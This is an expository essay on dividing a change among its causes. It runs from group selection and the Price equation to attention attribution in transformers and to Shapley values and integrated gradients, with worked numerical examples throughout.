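Earnshaw (2015), in *Group selection and contextual analysis*, defends contextual analysis against Okasha's problem cases, but finds that in some of them the share of selection due to groups is indeterminate. This happens when the effects of the individual's trait and the group's trait interact.

Suppose that some animals make an alarm call that only callers understand. A non-caller has one offspring, and a caller has 1 + 4X, where X is the fraction of callers in its group. A caller has two offspring in a group that is one quarter callers and four in a group that is three quarters callers. The difference between a non-caller in the first group and a caller in the second is 3. Calling alone contributes 1, and the better group alone contributes nothing. The other 2 appear only when both change, so calling's share of the difference can be anything from 1 to 3. Earnshaw concludes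 that one cannot separate selection into distinct levels at all where there is interaction. That is right about the shares, but an experimenter could still show that callers do better among other callers and that non-callers do not.

### Real groups and arbitrary groups

The partitions also depend on how a biologist draws the group boundaries. Suppose eight animals never interact, four of them have sharp eyes, and sharp eyes give an animal one extra offspring. If the four sharp-eyed animals form one group and the other four form another, the Price partition assigns the whole effect of 0.25 to selection between groups. If each group instead has two sharp-eyed animals and two others, it assigns the whole effect to selection within groups, even though the animals and their offspring are the same.

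Bourrat responded by distinguishing two senses of multilevel selection. In the conventional sense, it occurs whenever someone can divide a population into groups that differ in the trait and in fitness. In the factual sense, it occurs only if the groups exist independently of the person describing them. Contextual analysis is not enough to establish that they do. It assigns no effect to groups of animals that never interact, but it can find a group effect where animals interact across a whole population without forming groups, or where the boundary the biologist draws cuts real groups in half.

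Bourrat's criterion starts with whether the trait of the whole equals the sum of its members' traits, each measured alone in otherwise identical conditions. Bacteria in a biofilm, a layer of cells held together by material they secrete, resist antibiotics much better than the sum of their separate resistances would suggest. This shows that the bacteria interact, but Bourrat also requires the interactions to have boundaries, and biofilms may not meet that requirement.

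Under this criterion, whether groups exist is an empirical question, although in practice biologists often cannot isolate an organism without changing something else. The criterion does not determine how to divide selection once they have found real groups. The two groups of four have clear boundaries, but contextual analysis and the Price partition still divide selection in them differently.

### An experiment on water striders

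Thies and Watson argue in *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* that an experiment could settle that disagreement, because the two methods assume different mechanisms. Both methods express an individual's fitness as an individual component plus a group component. In contextual analysis the individual component is c₁x, which depends only on the individual's own trait, x. In the Price partition it is c₁(x − X), which also depends on the group's average trait, X, as it would if members of a group competed with one another. Thies and Watson draw each assumption as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects. Only the Price graph has an arrow from the group's average trait to the individual component.

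The main example is the water strider, an insect that lives on the surface of water. Aggressive males get more matings, but females leave patches where males harass them a lot, which reduces the chances of mating for every male there. Both methods treat the females' departure as a group effect, but they differ on the benefit of aggression. That benefit might depend only on a male's own aggression, if females respond to each male independently, or on his aggression relative to his rivals', if males have to guard their mates from one another.

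Suppose, with invented numbers, that a male's fitness is 2x − 3X plus a constant, where x is his own aggression and X is the average on his patch. If he moves from a patch with average aggression 0.25 to one with 0.75, he loses 1.5 offspring. Both graphs imply this, so we can't tell which is right by observing males on different patches or by moving them. Thies and Watson propose preventing females from leaving. If the contextual analysis graph is right, the whole effect of −3X came from females leaving, so fitness is now 2x and the move doesn't change it. If the Price graph is right, only −X came from females leaving, so fitness is now 2(x − X) and the male still loses one offspring by moving, because his rivals are more aggressive.

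The experiment works only if keeping females on the patch leaves competition between males unchanged. That may be hard to arrange, since males may compete less when more females are available. Thies and Watson do not claim that such interventions are feasible in any given species, and they call the causal structures behind both methods "highly contrived". They suggest that males on a patch may instead divide up the remaining females in proportion to their competitiveness. A male's number of offspring would then be roughly the number of females multiplied by his share. Because the causes interact in this product, the true structure may be one that neither graph represents.

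Even so, the proposal changes what counts as conventional. Two descriptions can give the same fitness for every individual but lead to different predictions about what would happen if someone blocked one route by which groups affect fitness, so the choice between those predictions is not conventional.

But a result in favour of the Price graph would not end the argument about group selection, because both sides could accept every result of the experiment and still calculate the group's contribution differently. The result would show that a male on an aggressive patch loses one offspring to competition and half an offspring because females leave. Thies and Watson count only the second loss as a group effect, because competition redistributes matings within a patch. Goodnight and colleagues, who studied soft selection in 1992, counted it as group selection because an individual's fitness depends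 on which group it is in.

### Exact equations with misleading terms

A further way to separate facts from conventions is to ask whether the terms in an equation describe anything that stays the same when the population changes. van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, starts from the selection term of the Price equation, Cov(w, p), where p is an individual's genetic score for a trait, between 0 and 1. Suppose that a biologist fits a regression of fitness on p. The regression predicts a fitness ŵ for each individual and leaves an error, w − ŵ. Provided that the regression includes a constant and a term proportional to p, the usual method of fitting, least squares, makes the errors uncorrelated with p. Therefore

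Cov(ŵ, p) = Cov(w, p)

whatever other terms the regression contains. Van Veelen calls the result the Generalized Price equation. If offspring resemble their parents exactly, a straight-line regression gives

w̄Δp̄ = β₁Var(p)

and a regression with a squared term gives

w̄Δp̄ = β₁Var(p) + β₂Cov(p, p²)

Both equations are exact for every population, even if the true relation between the trait and fitness is neither linear nor quadratic, but β₁ generally has a different value in each. So an equation can be exact without its terms measuring separate causes.

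Van Veelen demonstrated this with simulated data. The data had 2,500 parents at each of eleven scores, p, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The expected number of offspring was 1 + p², so the true linear coefficient was 0 and the true quadratic coefficient was 1. The regression with a squared term gave estimates of 0.040 and 0.944. The straight-line regression gave a linear coefficient of 0.984, yet its version of the Price equation was still exact. Including an unnecessary term did much less harm than omitting a necessary one. When van Veelen generated data with a linear coefficient of 1 and no quadratic effect, the regression with a squared term gave a linear coefficient of 0.998 and a quadratic coefficient within 0.02 of zero.

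The figure of 0.984 depends on which parents were in the population. On average, a straight-line regression returns

β₁ + β₂Cov(p, p²)/Var(p)

and for scores spread evenly over a range, the ratio on the right is twice the average score. The average in the simulation was 0.5, so the expected result was 1. If the parents' scores had run only from 0 to 0.4, the expected result would have been 0.4, and if they had run from 0.6 to 1, it would have been 1.6. A correctly specified regression would return about 0 and 1 each time. Van Veelen therefore treats coefficients that change with the make-up of the population as a symptom of misspecification, meaning that the regression lacks a term it needs.

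The altruism example has the same symptom if the regression leaves out the group. Regressing fitness on an individual's own trait gives a coefficient of 0.25 in the two groups of four. If the same four altruists were divided evenly between the groups, the coefficient would be −1, although altruism's effects on fitness would be the same. The coefficient correctly predicts whether altruism will spread in each case, but it isn't the effect of altruism on the altruist. Adding the group's average to the regression gives −1 for the individual's trait and 5 for the group's average however the altruists are divided, as long as the two groups differ enough for the regression to estimate both.

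Van Veelen uses this to explain the long argument about whether Hamilton's rule is general. One can always define the cost and benefit as regression coefficients so that rB − C has the right sign. But the rule that ignores recipients altogether also always has the right sign, and nobody thinks it explains altruism. When a benefit depends on both partners having the trait, van Veelen favours an extended rule, which the biologist David Queller proposed in 1985:

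r₀₁b₀₁ + r₁₁b₁₁ > c

Here b₀₁ is the benefit from a partner's trait alone, and b₁₁ is the extra benefit when both partners have the trait. Each r measures how strongly having the gene is associated with receiving that benefit. Under the older rule, the extra benefit has to be included in B and C, so both vary with how common the gene is.

Constancy is a useful test, but not proof. If every population in the quadratic example had an average score of 0.5 and an even spread, the wrong coefficient would stay at about 1. Real coefficients can also change because the environment has changed. Real data also vary by chance, and adding terms nearly always improves the fit, so researchers need statistical tests to decide when to stop adding them.

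In the reviews the journal eLife published with *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, one reviewer objected to the word "generalized", since the new equation applies in the same circumstances as Price's. Van Veelen agreed but kept the name for lack of a better one. Another reviewer noted that biologists rarely estimate even the two coefficients of the ordinary rule, and usually test it indirectly by comparing degrees of relatedness. Van Veelen replied that Hamilton's rule can't fail on the regression definition, so biologists should stop testing whether it holds and find out which version suits each behaviour. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on the paper, welcomed a framework for nonlinear cooperation that was "taking shape".

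Defenders of the single rule often describe its changing coefficients as dynamic insufficiency, meaning that the equation lacks the information needed to predict later generations. Van Veelen thinks this confuses two problems. A model that did not specify who will interact with whom in the next generation would be insufficient for prediction even if its coefficients were correct. The coefficients change, on van Veelen's account, because the regression has the wrong form. *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (van Veelen, 2020) had also denied that all group selection is kin selection, so the scope of the equivalence is in dispute too.

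Van Veelen's test can't distinguish between contextual analysis, the Price partition and the neighbour approach in the altruism example, because the coefficients of all three stay the same however the altruists are distributed (for the neighbour approach, as long as groups have four members). The test can show that a regression lacks a needed term, but these three differ only in their choice of variables.

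### What remains conventional

Whether group selection occurs is mostly a factual question once the term is defined. Under soft selection, an individual's fitness depends on its group, and groups do not differ in output. Biologists can check both statements, and only the choice of which to call group selection is conventional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) separates further questions that people often confuse, such as whether selection acts on groups as wholes and whether groups have adaptations of their own. Selection at the group level does not imply that groups have such adaptations.

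Reasonable partitions do not always agree on which level contributes more. In the altruism example, contextual analysis and the Price partition both assign more to the group. Both count the individual's part as negative, so the group's part must be larger for altruism to spread. But the neighbour approach credits the whole rise to the individual. Contextual analysis and the Price partition can also disagree with each other. Suppose there are two groups of ten animals, one with nine sharp-eyed members and the other with one, and sharp eyes again add one offspring. The Price partition assigns 0.16 to selection between groups and 0.09 to selection within them. Contextual analysis assigns all 0.25 to individuals.

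The case for conventionalism is strongest on how much each level contributes. Where the individual's trait and the group's interact, as in the example of the alarm calls, there may be no determinate share. Where they don't, each figure can still be the answer to a different factual question. If the two groups of four were rearranged so that each had two altruists, altruists would fall from 50% to 37.5% of the population in the next generation instead of rising to 53.125%, a difference of 15.625 percentage points. If the groups stayed as they were, but every member of the less productive group had one more offspring and every member of the other group had one fewer, each group would have eight offspring in total. Altruists would then fall to 40.625%, a difference of 12.5 points.

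Multiplying these differences by the average fitness of 2 gives 0.3125, the figure from contextual analysis, and 0.25, the figure from the Price partition. The first measures the effect of sorting altruists into different groups, and the second measures the effect of one group producing more offspring than the other. Both are facts about the population, but calling either one the contribution of group selection is a convention.

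## The same arithmetic inside a neural network

The biological partitions all divide a change in an average, and an average is a sum of products: each parent's share of the population multiplied by its trait value. Neural networks compute sums of products at almost every step. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, extends the earlier comparison between the Price equation and a change in a product to well-known formulas from other fields. All of them follow from one rule:

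Δ(bx) = bΔx + x′Δb

A prime marks a new value. The first term is the effect of changing x while b keeps its old value. The second is the effect of changing b once x has its new value.

If x is each parent's share of the population and b its trait value, summing over the parents gives the Price equation. The same rule gives Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which concerns changes in average fitness. It also gives the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which economists use to study wage discrimination. This splits the wage gap between two groups into a part due to differences in characteristics such as education and a part due to differences in what each group earns for the same education.

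Suppose, with invented figures, that one group averages 12 years of education and earns 2 units per year of it, while another averages 16 years and earns 3 units. Average incomes are 24 and 48, so the gap is 24. Frank's rule assigns 2 × 4 = 8 to education and 16 × 1 = 16 to the difference in pay rates, which may reflect discrimination. But the rule has an equally exact twin:

Δ(bx) = b′Δx + xΔb

This version values the extra education at the second group's rate. It assigns 12 to education and 12 to pay rates, so the part that may reflect discrimination falls from two thirds of the gap to half. The two versions differ by ΔbΔx, which is 4 here. If b and x are the sides of a rectangle, lengthening both sides adds two strips and a corner. The corner is the interaction, and it is counted with a different strip in each version.

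Frank works with the first version and notes that econometricians have spent decades on the choice of reference group. According to Frank, the algebra is purely descriptive and becomes causal only when someone interprets the coefficients as effects and chooses what to hold fixed.

### Why small changes are easier to divide

As the differences between the two groups get smaller, the corner shrinks faster than the strips. If the groups differed by only 0.04 years of education and 0.01 units of pay per year, the strips would be 0.08 and 0.12, a hundredth of their former size, but the corner would be 0.0004, a ten-thousandth of its former size. For infinitesimal changes the corner disappears, so calculus has a single product rule, d(bx) = b dx + x db.

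Neural networks learn by using this rule. Backpropagation, the standard training method, works backwards from the network's error to calculate how a tiny change in each parameter would alter that error. The training program then adjusts all the parameters slightly and repeats the calculation. Frank compares this with natural selection, in which reproductive success changes the frequencies of the genes that contributed to it. Interactions hinder both processes, but both usually work well enough. Network training does so partly because its steps are small, so it recalculates the effects before the neglected corners can build up.

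The whole difference between two prompts may not be a small change. One could cut a large change into many tiny steps, each with a unique division between the causes, and add up the results, but the totals depend on the route. In the wage example, changing education first and pay second attributes 8 to education and 16 to pay. The opposite order gives 12 and 12, and changing both together at a steady pace gives 10 and 14.

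Treating a large change as if it were one tiny step is worse. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an input of 3 feeds two quantities, 3 × 4 = 12 and 3 × 5 = 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180. The gradient estimate is 360, because it adds the effects of removing each quantity while the other keeps its full value, and each of those effects is 180. The whole 180 is interaction, and the estimate includes it twice. Edin and colleagues correct this by dividing by two, which they acknowledge is too coarse when a component contributes more to one factor than to the other.

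### An attention weight and a value

An attention head computes a value at each of many positions in a text, multiplies each value by an attention weight, and adds up the products. A value is a list of numbers, but it can be treated as a single number if the outcome is one output score. Suppose that between two prompts the weight A on one position rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the value v there rises from 1 to 3, while the values at all other positions are zero. The head's output then rises from 0.2 to 2.4, a total effect of 2.2.

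| How the change is divided | Value's share | Weight's share |
|---|---|---|
| Value changes first | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Weight changes first | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Interaction split equally | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The interaction is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, more than half of the total. The first split attributes the rise in the head's output mainly to the head attending more to this position, and the second attributes it mainly to the larger value there. All three splits are consistent with every measurement of the head, including experiments that change the weight and the value separately.

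Some reasonable rules rank the two causes in the same order. The weight makes the larger difference both when each changes alone (0.6 against 0.4) and when each changes last (1.8 against 1.6). The value ranks first only if it receives more than about 58% of the interaction. Researchers use rules that favour one factor this strongly, though such rules may sound artificial.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that starts with an output score and works backwards, dividing the score at each step among the quantities that produced it. CP-LRP treats attention weights as constants and gives all the credit to the values, while AttnLRP splits the credit equally between the weights and the values. On the second prompt, where the head's output is 2.4, CP-LRP would assign 2.4 to the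 value, and AttnLRP would assign 1.2 each to the value and the weight.

When a network multiplies three factors, the credit each receives from equal splitting depends on how the programmer groups the multiplication, so equal splitting is less neutral than it looks. You and colleagues give the example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies the first two numbers first, splitting equally at each step gives the three factors 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, they get 12, 6 and 6. To test this on real networks, they built two small attention networks that had the same parameters and computed the same function, but multiplied their matrices in different orders. The AttnLRP attributions from the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79.

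They also checked which version better matched the effects of removing single words from the input of BERT, an older language model. On short film reviews, CP-LRP's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with those effects and AttnLRP's had 0.22. On longer reviews the two were nearly level, at 0.26 and 0.25. This is a reason to prefer CP-LRP for predicting the effect of removing a word. It doesn't show that values deserve all the credit, because removal effects are not shares of a total. Setting any one factor in 2 × 3 × 4 to zero lowers the product by the full 24, so the three removal effects add up to 72.

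### Freezing the attention

Anthropic's attribution graphs come from the method described earlier, which freezes each head's attention pattern (its full set of attention weights) on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that the nodes of a graph are mainly learned features. The strength of a connection between two features is the first feature's activity multiplied by a weight, which is constant because the attention patterns are frozen.

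In the example of the head, with A frozen at 0.8, raising the value from 1 to 3 counts for 1.6. The other 0.6, which comes from the change in attention, does not appear in the graph. The graph shows what the head moved from one position to another, but not why.

That omission can remove the most interesting part of the explanation. One prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the output, which shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because the word was in the text. It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt" before. On a multiple-choice question, the graph shows the letter B leading to the answer B, but not how the model found the right option. Ameisen and colleagues report that in many cases this makes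 their graphs "essentially useless".

The practice is older than these graphs. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) separates two functions of an attention head, determining which tokens to take information from and what information to take, and attributes only the second. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which freezes attention in an image model, describes this as "a modeling assumption about the explanation question". That seems right, since "What information flowed, given this attention pattern?" has a definite answer, but a different one from "Why did the output change?"

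Fisher made a similar choice in 1930. In his theorem, each gene variant has a frequency and an average effect on fitness. He isolated the part of the change in average fitness that comes from changes in frequency by holding the average effects at their old values. Suppose half of a population carries a variant, and carriers have a fitness of 1.2 while the others have 0.8. Carriers rise to 60% of the next generation. The variant's average effect is 0.4, so Fisher's part of the change is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. This equals the variance in fitness, as it should under the theorem.

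Now suppose the environment also changes, and the variant's advantage shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1. Average fitness falls from 1 to 0.86. Fisher's equation splits this fall of 0.14 into a gain of 0.04 from natural selection and a loss of 0.18 from the variant's smaller advantage. Critics object that natural selection can also alter the average effects, because genes interact, so the first term leaves out part of what natural selection does. Frank replies that Fisher wanted to isolate one force, not predict changes in average fitness, and sees no way to settle whether isolating it is useful or misleading.

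Neither Frank nor Ameisen and colleagues draw the parallel between Fisher's average effects and frozen attention, although Frank compares Fisher's method with the way training adjusts some parameters while holding others fixed. In both cases, researchers hold one factor of a product constant so that the effects of the other add up, but the factor they hold constant may depend on what they allow to change. A feature early in a network can affect where a later head attends, just as natural selection can affect what a gene does. Fisher's equation has a second term for everything the first leaves out, so its terms add up to the total change. An attribution graph with frozen attention has no such term, so in the example of the head, the graph would not show that 0.6 was missing.

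### Attributing the attention pattern too

Later work at Anthropic tried to explain the attention patterns themselves. A head calculates its attention weights from scores, one for each position it could attend to. Each score is the product of a query, from the position receiving the information, and a key, from the position that might supply it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes the query and the key as sums of learned features and multiplies out the product. The score then becomes a sum of terms, most of which combine one feature from the query's position with one from the key's.

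This method doesn't have to divide an interaction between two features, because it assigns the interaction to the pair. If a query feature has strength 2, a key feature has strength 3, and their product adds 6 to the score, the method assigns 6 to the pair and nothing to either feature alone. The drawback is that there are many pairs to list. Ameisen and colleagues found roughly a hundred active features at each position, which would make about 10,000 pairs for a single score.

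For the prompt about Aunt Sally, Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When they suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in calculating those heads' scores, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead of repeating "Sally". On the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the right option. The frozen graphs had shown neither mechanism. Whether these features affected the answer is a factual question, and the researchers answered it by experiment without dividing credit between queries and keys.

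Other groups have taken different approaches. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for the directions in which queries and keys must match to produce a high attention score. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes graphs from a team at Fudan University with nodes for both attention and MLPs. But freezing remains common. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses it, and a November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still describes circuit tracing with fixed attention patterns.

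Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that explaining an attention score does not fully explain the attention pattern, because positions compete for attention. A head may attend to a word because of something about that word, or because the other words scored lower.

### Competition for a fixed total

This competition comes from softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into weights:

Aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

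The weights always add up to one. Adding 5 to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, which leaves the weights unchanged. The weights therefore depend only on the differences between scores.

Suppose the head in the example can attend to only two positions. For the first one's weight to go from 0.2 to 0.8, its score must go from 1.39 below the other's to 1.39 above it. A rise of 2.77 in its own score alone would do this, and so would a fall of 2.77 in the other's alone. The scores show which happened, but the head's output is the same either way. In the basic form of attention, adding a fixed vector to every key shifts all the scores for a given query equally, without changing the weights. Two heads could therefore behave identically on every input, even though one raised the first score and the other lowered the second.

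Softmax attention therefore has the structure of soft selection, where members compete for shares of a fixed group output. Each receiving position corresponds to a group, the positions it attends to are the members, and their weights are their shares of its output. Each receiving position has exactly one unit of attention to distribute, however high its scores are, so no group can outproduce another. The comparison depends on this fixed output, because shares add up to one in any population, whether or not selection is soft.

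Several papers connect attention with evolution, but the comparison with soft selection goes further than they do. *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (Bethencourt de León and Holm, 2026) treats attention weights as changing gradually over time instead of jumping to their final values. The weights then follow a version of the replicator equation, a standard equation in evolutionary game theory in which a type's share grows if its payoff is above average. The scores act as payoffs, and an extra term counteracts the concentration of weight on a few positions. If the scores stay fixed, the weights settle at exactly the softmax values.

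Other papers find similar equations in training. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) shows that each training step raises or lowers a score according to how the value at that position compares with the attention-weighted average. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) also notes a resemblance to replicator dynamics. These results concern how a network changes as it learns, rather than how a trained network responds to a prompt.

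The Price equation applies to a single head if we treat attention weights as population shares and values as traits. The head's output is then the average trait. In the example, the first position's "fitness" is 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the second's is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The selection term is 0.6 and the transmission term is 1.6, the same figures as when the weight changes first. The equation is exact here too, but like the product rule, it gives no reason to choose that split.

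The value at the other position also matters. If it were 1 on both prompts instead of 0, the output would rise from 1 to 2.6. The selection term would be zero, because moving attention between two positions with equal values has no effect, just as selection can't change the average of a trait that doesn't vary. But if the first value changed before the weights did, the shift in attention would account for 1.2 of the 1.6 increase. Both splits are exact, and they are compatible because the first measures the shift's effect before the value changes and the second measures it afterwards.

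Edin and colleagues show how this can mislead an experimenter. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions with values of 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing the first score moves its weight to the second position, and suppressing the second score moves its weight to the first. In both cases the output stays at 1. Suppressing both scores moves all the attention to the third position, and the output falls to 0. The two scores therefore appear unimportant when tested one at a time, although together they account for the whole output. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and detected it in every input they examined, between 65 and 1,200 times per input on average, depending on the model and dataset. Their method estimates the joint effect, but they note that the choice between joint and individual effects depends on the causal question.

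### Layer normalisation

Networks create a similar kind of competition when they rescale their activations. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a list of activations from each entry, then divides the results by the list's standard deviation. The subtraction turns each entry x into x − X, where X is the mean. This is the fitness function from the soft selection example, in which an individual's fitness rose with its own trait and fell at the same rate with its group's average.

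Take the list 1, 1, 1, 0. Its mean is 0.75, and subtracting that from each entry gives 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.75. If the last entry rises to 1, all four results become 0. The first three results each fall by 0.25, although their inputs did not change. Someone using the variables of contextual analysis would attribute this fall to the rise in the list's average, whereas someone using those of the Price partition would attribute it to the drop in each entry's standing relative to the average, and would give the average itself no effect. Both accounts give the same result for any change to the list.

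This subtraction involves no interaction, so the choice has the same source as in the biological example, because each entry is part of the average the network compares it with. Dividing by the standard deviation does create interactions, because changing one entry rescales all the others. Edin and colleagues describe this as a "zero-sum dynamic", in which the normalisation shrinks the contributions of all the other components when one grows. That is close to the comparison with soft selection, but it concerns the division rather than the subtraction, and they do not make the link to biology. Attribution graphs freeze the divisor for the same reason that they freeze attention. The subtraction does not need to be frozen, because its effects are already additive.

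Some networks use a simpler version that divides without first subtracting the mean. The formula x − X no longer applies, but the squares of the entries still have a fixed total, so one square can grow only if others shrink.

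## Dividing a prediction among input features

A lender's model might take in an applicant's income, debts and payment history and return a probability of repayment. To explain one prediction, researchers usually compare the applicant with a baseline, such as an average applicant, and divide the difference in output among the features. The result depends heavily on the baseline, but even with a fixed baseline there is more than one way to divide the difference. The simplest is to change the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and credit each feature with the change in output that follows.

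Take a model with two features,

f = 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁x₂

and move from a baseline of (0,0) to an input of (1,1). The output rises from 0 to 6. If x₁ changes first, it adds 2, and x₂ then adds 4. If x₂ changes first, it adds 1, and x₁ then adds 5. As before, the interaction (here 3) goes to whichever feature changes last. Averaging the two orders gives 3.5 to x₁ and 2.5 to x₂.

Even the sign of a share can depend on the order in which the features change. If f = x₁ + x₂ − 3x₁x₂, the output falls from 0 to −1 when both features change from 0 to 1. Whichever feature changes first gets +1, and the other gets −2. The average is −0.5 for each, so both features appear to lower the output, but each raises it when the other is absent.

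If we replace the 3 in this formula with a 2, the output is 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise. Both features now have an average share of zero, although changing either one always changes the output. A share of zero therefore doesn't show that a feature has no effect.

### The Shapley value

The average over all possible orders is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. SHAP, a popular family of methods that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies it to the features of a model. Let v(S) be the change in output when the features in the set S take their actual values and the rest stay at the baseline. With n features, the share of feature i is

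φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the difference that feature i makes when it joins S. The first is the fraction of the n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, set out as follows:

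- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total effect. (In machine learning, the usual name is completeness.)
- Dummy: a feature that adds the same amount whatever else is present gets exactly that amount.
- Anonymity: relabelling the features doesn't change their shares.
- Linearity: if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs.

The proof also shows how the rule divides interactions. Any v is a sum of pure interactions, one for each set of features R, where a pure interaction contributes an amount d(R) if every feature in R is present and nothing otherwise. (If R has one member, d(R) is that feature's effect on its own.) Features outside R make no difference to that interaction, so by the dummy axiom they get nothing from it. The features in R play interchangeable roles, so by anonymity they get equal shares. By efficiency those shares add up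 to d(R), so each is d(R) divided by the number of features in R. By linearity, a feature's total is the sum of its shares from all the sets. In the first example, x₁ gets its own 2 plus half of the interaction's 3, and x₂ gets its own 1 plus the other half.

### Changing all the features together

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, changes all the features together at a steady pace, like the route that gave 10 and 14 in the wage example. A feature's attribution is the sum of its contributions along this straight line from the baseline to the input:

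IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and t runs from 0 to 1 along the line. In the first example both features equal t, so the output rises with x₁ at a rate of 2 + 3t and with x₂ at a rate of 1 + 3t. These rates average 3.5 and 2.5, which match the Shapley values.

The Shapley value and integrated gradients can disagree when a model contains higher powers. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) discusses a function that amounts to x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. If both features go from 0 to 1, so does the output. The Shapley value attributes half of this change to each feature, while integrated gradients attributes 100/101 to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive, given the function's structure.

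That depends on what the features are. The Shapley value uses only the outputs where each feature has either its baseline value or its actual value, and x₁¹⁰⁰ equals x₁ at both 0 and 1. If x₁ records whether an applicant owns a home, it has no values in between, so the power of 100 never affects a prediction. If x₁ is the brightness of a pixel, the values in between are possible inputs, which is some reason to take them into account.

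Other paths from the baseline to the input also give shares that add up to the total. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only the straight line satisfies certain axioms, but other researchers found counterexamples to both steps of the argument. For example, the symmetry axiom applied only to pairs of features with the same baseline value and the same actual value, so a path could be straight in those cases and bend in all others.

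Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the argument by adding two axioms. The first, non-decreasing positivity, rules out negative shares if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards their actual values. Together with completeness, linearity and a dummy axiom, it implies that a method must use a single path or an average over paths, and that no feature ever moves backwards along them. The second, affine scale invariance, requires the shares to stay the same when a feature's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The path must then have the same shape for every input, so it can't be straight where the symmetry axiom applies and bent elsewhere, and the straight line is the only single path that qualifies.

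The Shapley value also satisfies all of these axioms, but it averages over n! paths that each change one feature at a time. Only the requirement of a single path rules it out, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say they prefer a single path because it takes less computation.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give three other characterisations of integrated gradients that don't require a single path. One uses an axiom called proportionality, which requires each feature's share to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Suppose two people invest 1 and 3 units, and the return is the cube of the total investment, which is 64. Proportionality requires shares of 16 and 48. Integrated gradients gives these shares, but the Shapley value gives 19 and 45. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this axiom seems at first to make more sense for sharing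 costs than for explaining models. They also doubt that there is a single best attribution method.

### What a uniqueness theorem establishes

Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) write in their survey of the theory, *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, that uniqueness gives the Shapley value "strong theoretical justification". The argument is that the axioms are reasonable demands, so breaking one of them makes a rule worse.

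Gevaert and Saeys give an example that supports this defence. Three players earn 1, 2 and 4 on their own. Player 1 always adds exactly 1 to what a group earns, players 2 and 3 earn 7 together, and all three earn 8. Paying each player the average earnings of the groups it belongs to gives 4.25, 5 and 6. These payments add up to 15.25 instead of 8, and player 1 would get a rise whenever player 2 became more productive. The Shapley values are 1, 2.5 and 4.5, which add up to 8.

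This case against the average-earnings rule is convincing, but it needs only efficiency and the dummy axiom, which don't determine how to split the extra 1 that players 2 and 3 earn by working together. Gevaert and Saeys report a theorem by Robert Weber that drops anonymity and instead requires that a feature never get a negative share when adding features never lowers the output. The rules that remain are exactly the weighted averages over orders, with any weights. For two features, they allow every split of the interaction, from all of it going to x₁ to all of it going to x₂, and adding anonymity selects the equal split.

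The original paper on SHAP obscured the importance of this axiom. Lundberg and Lee claimed that they didn't need to assume equal treatment of interchangeable features because it followed from another axiom, consistency. Consistency means that if a feature makes at least as large a difference in one model as in another, whatever other features are present, its share in the first is at least as large. A counterexample by van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, shows that equal treatment does not follow from consistency. The rule of always changing x₁ first is enough to show this, because it is consistent and its shares add up, but it splits the first example into 2 and 4.

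One defence of anonymity is that x₁ and x₂ play the same role in the term 3x₁x₂, so the formula gives no reason to split the credit unequally. Sometimes there is a reason outside the formula. If an applicant's education helped to determine their income, a lender might sensibly change education first every time. Even without such a reason, an equal split is a fair way to share credit for the interaction, but it doesn't show that each feature produced half of it.

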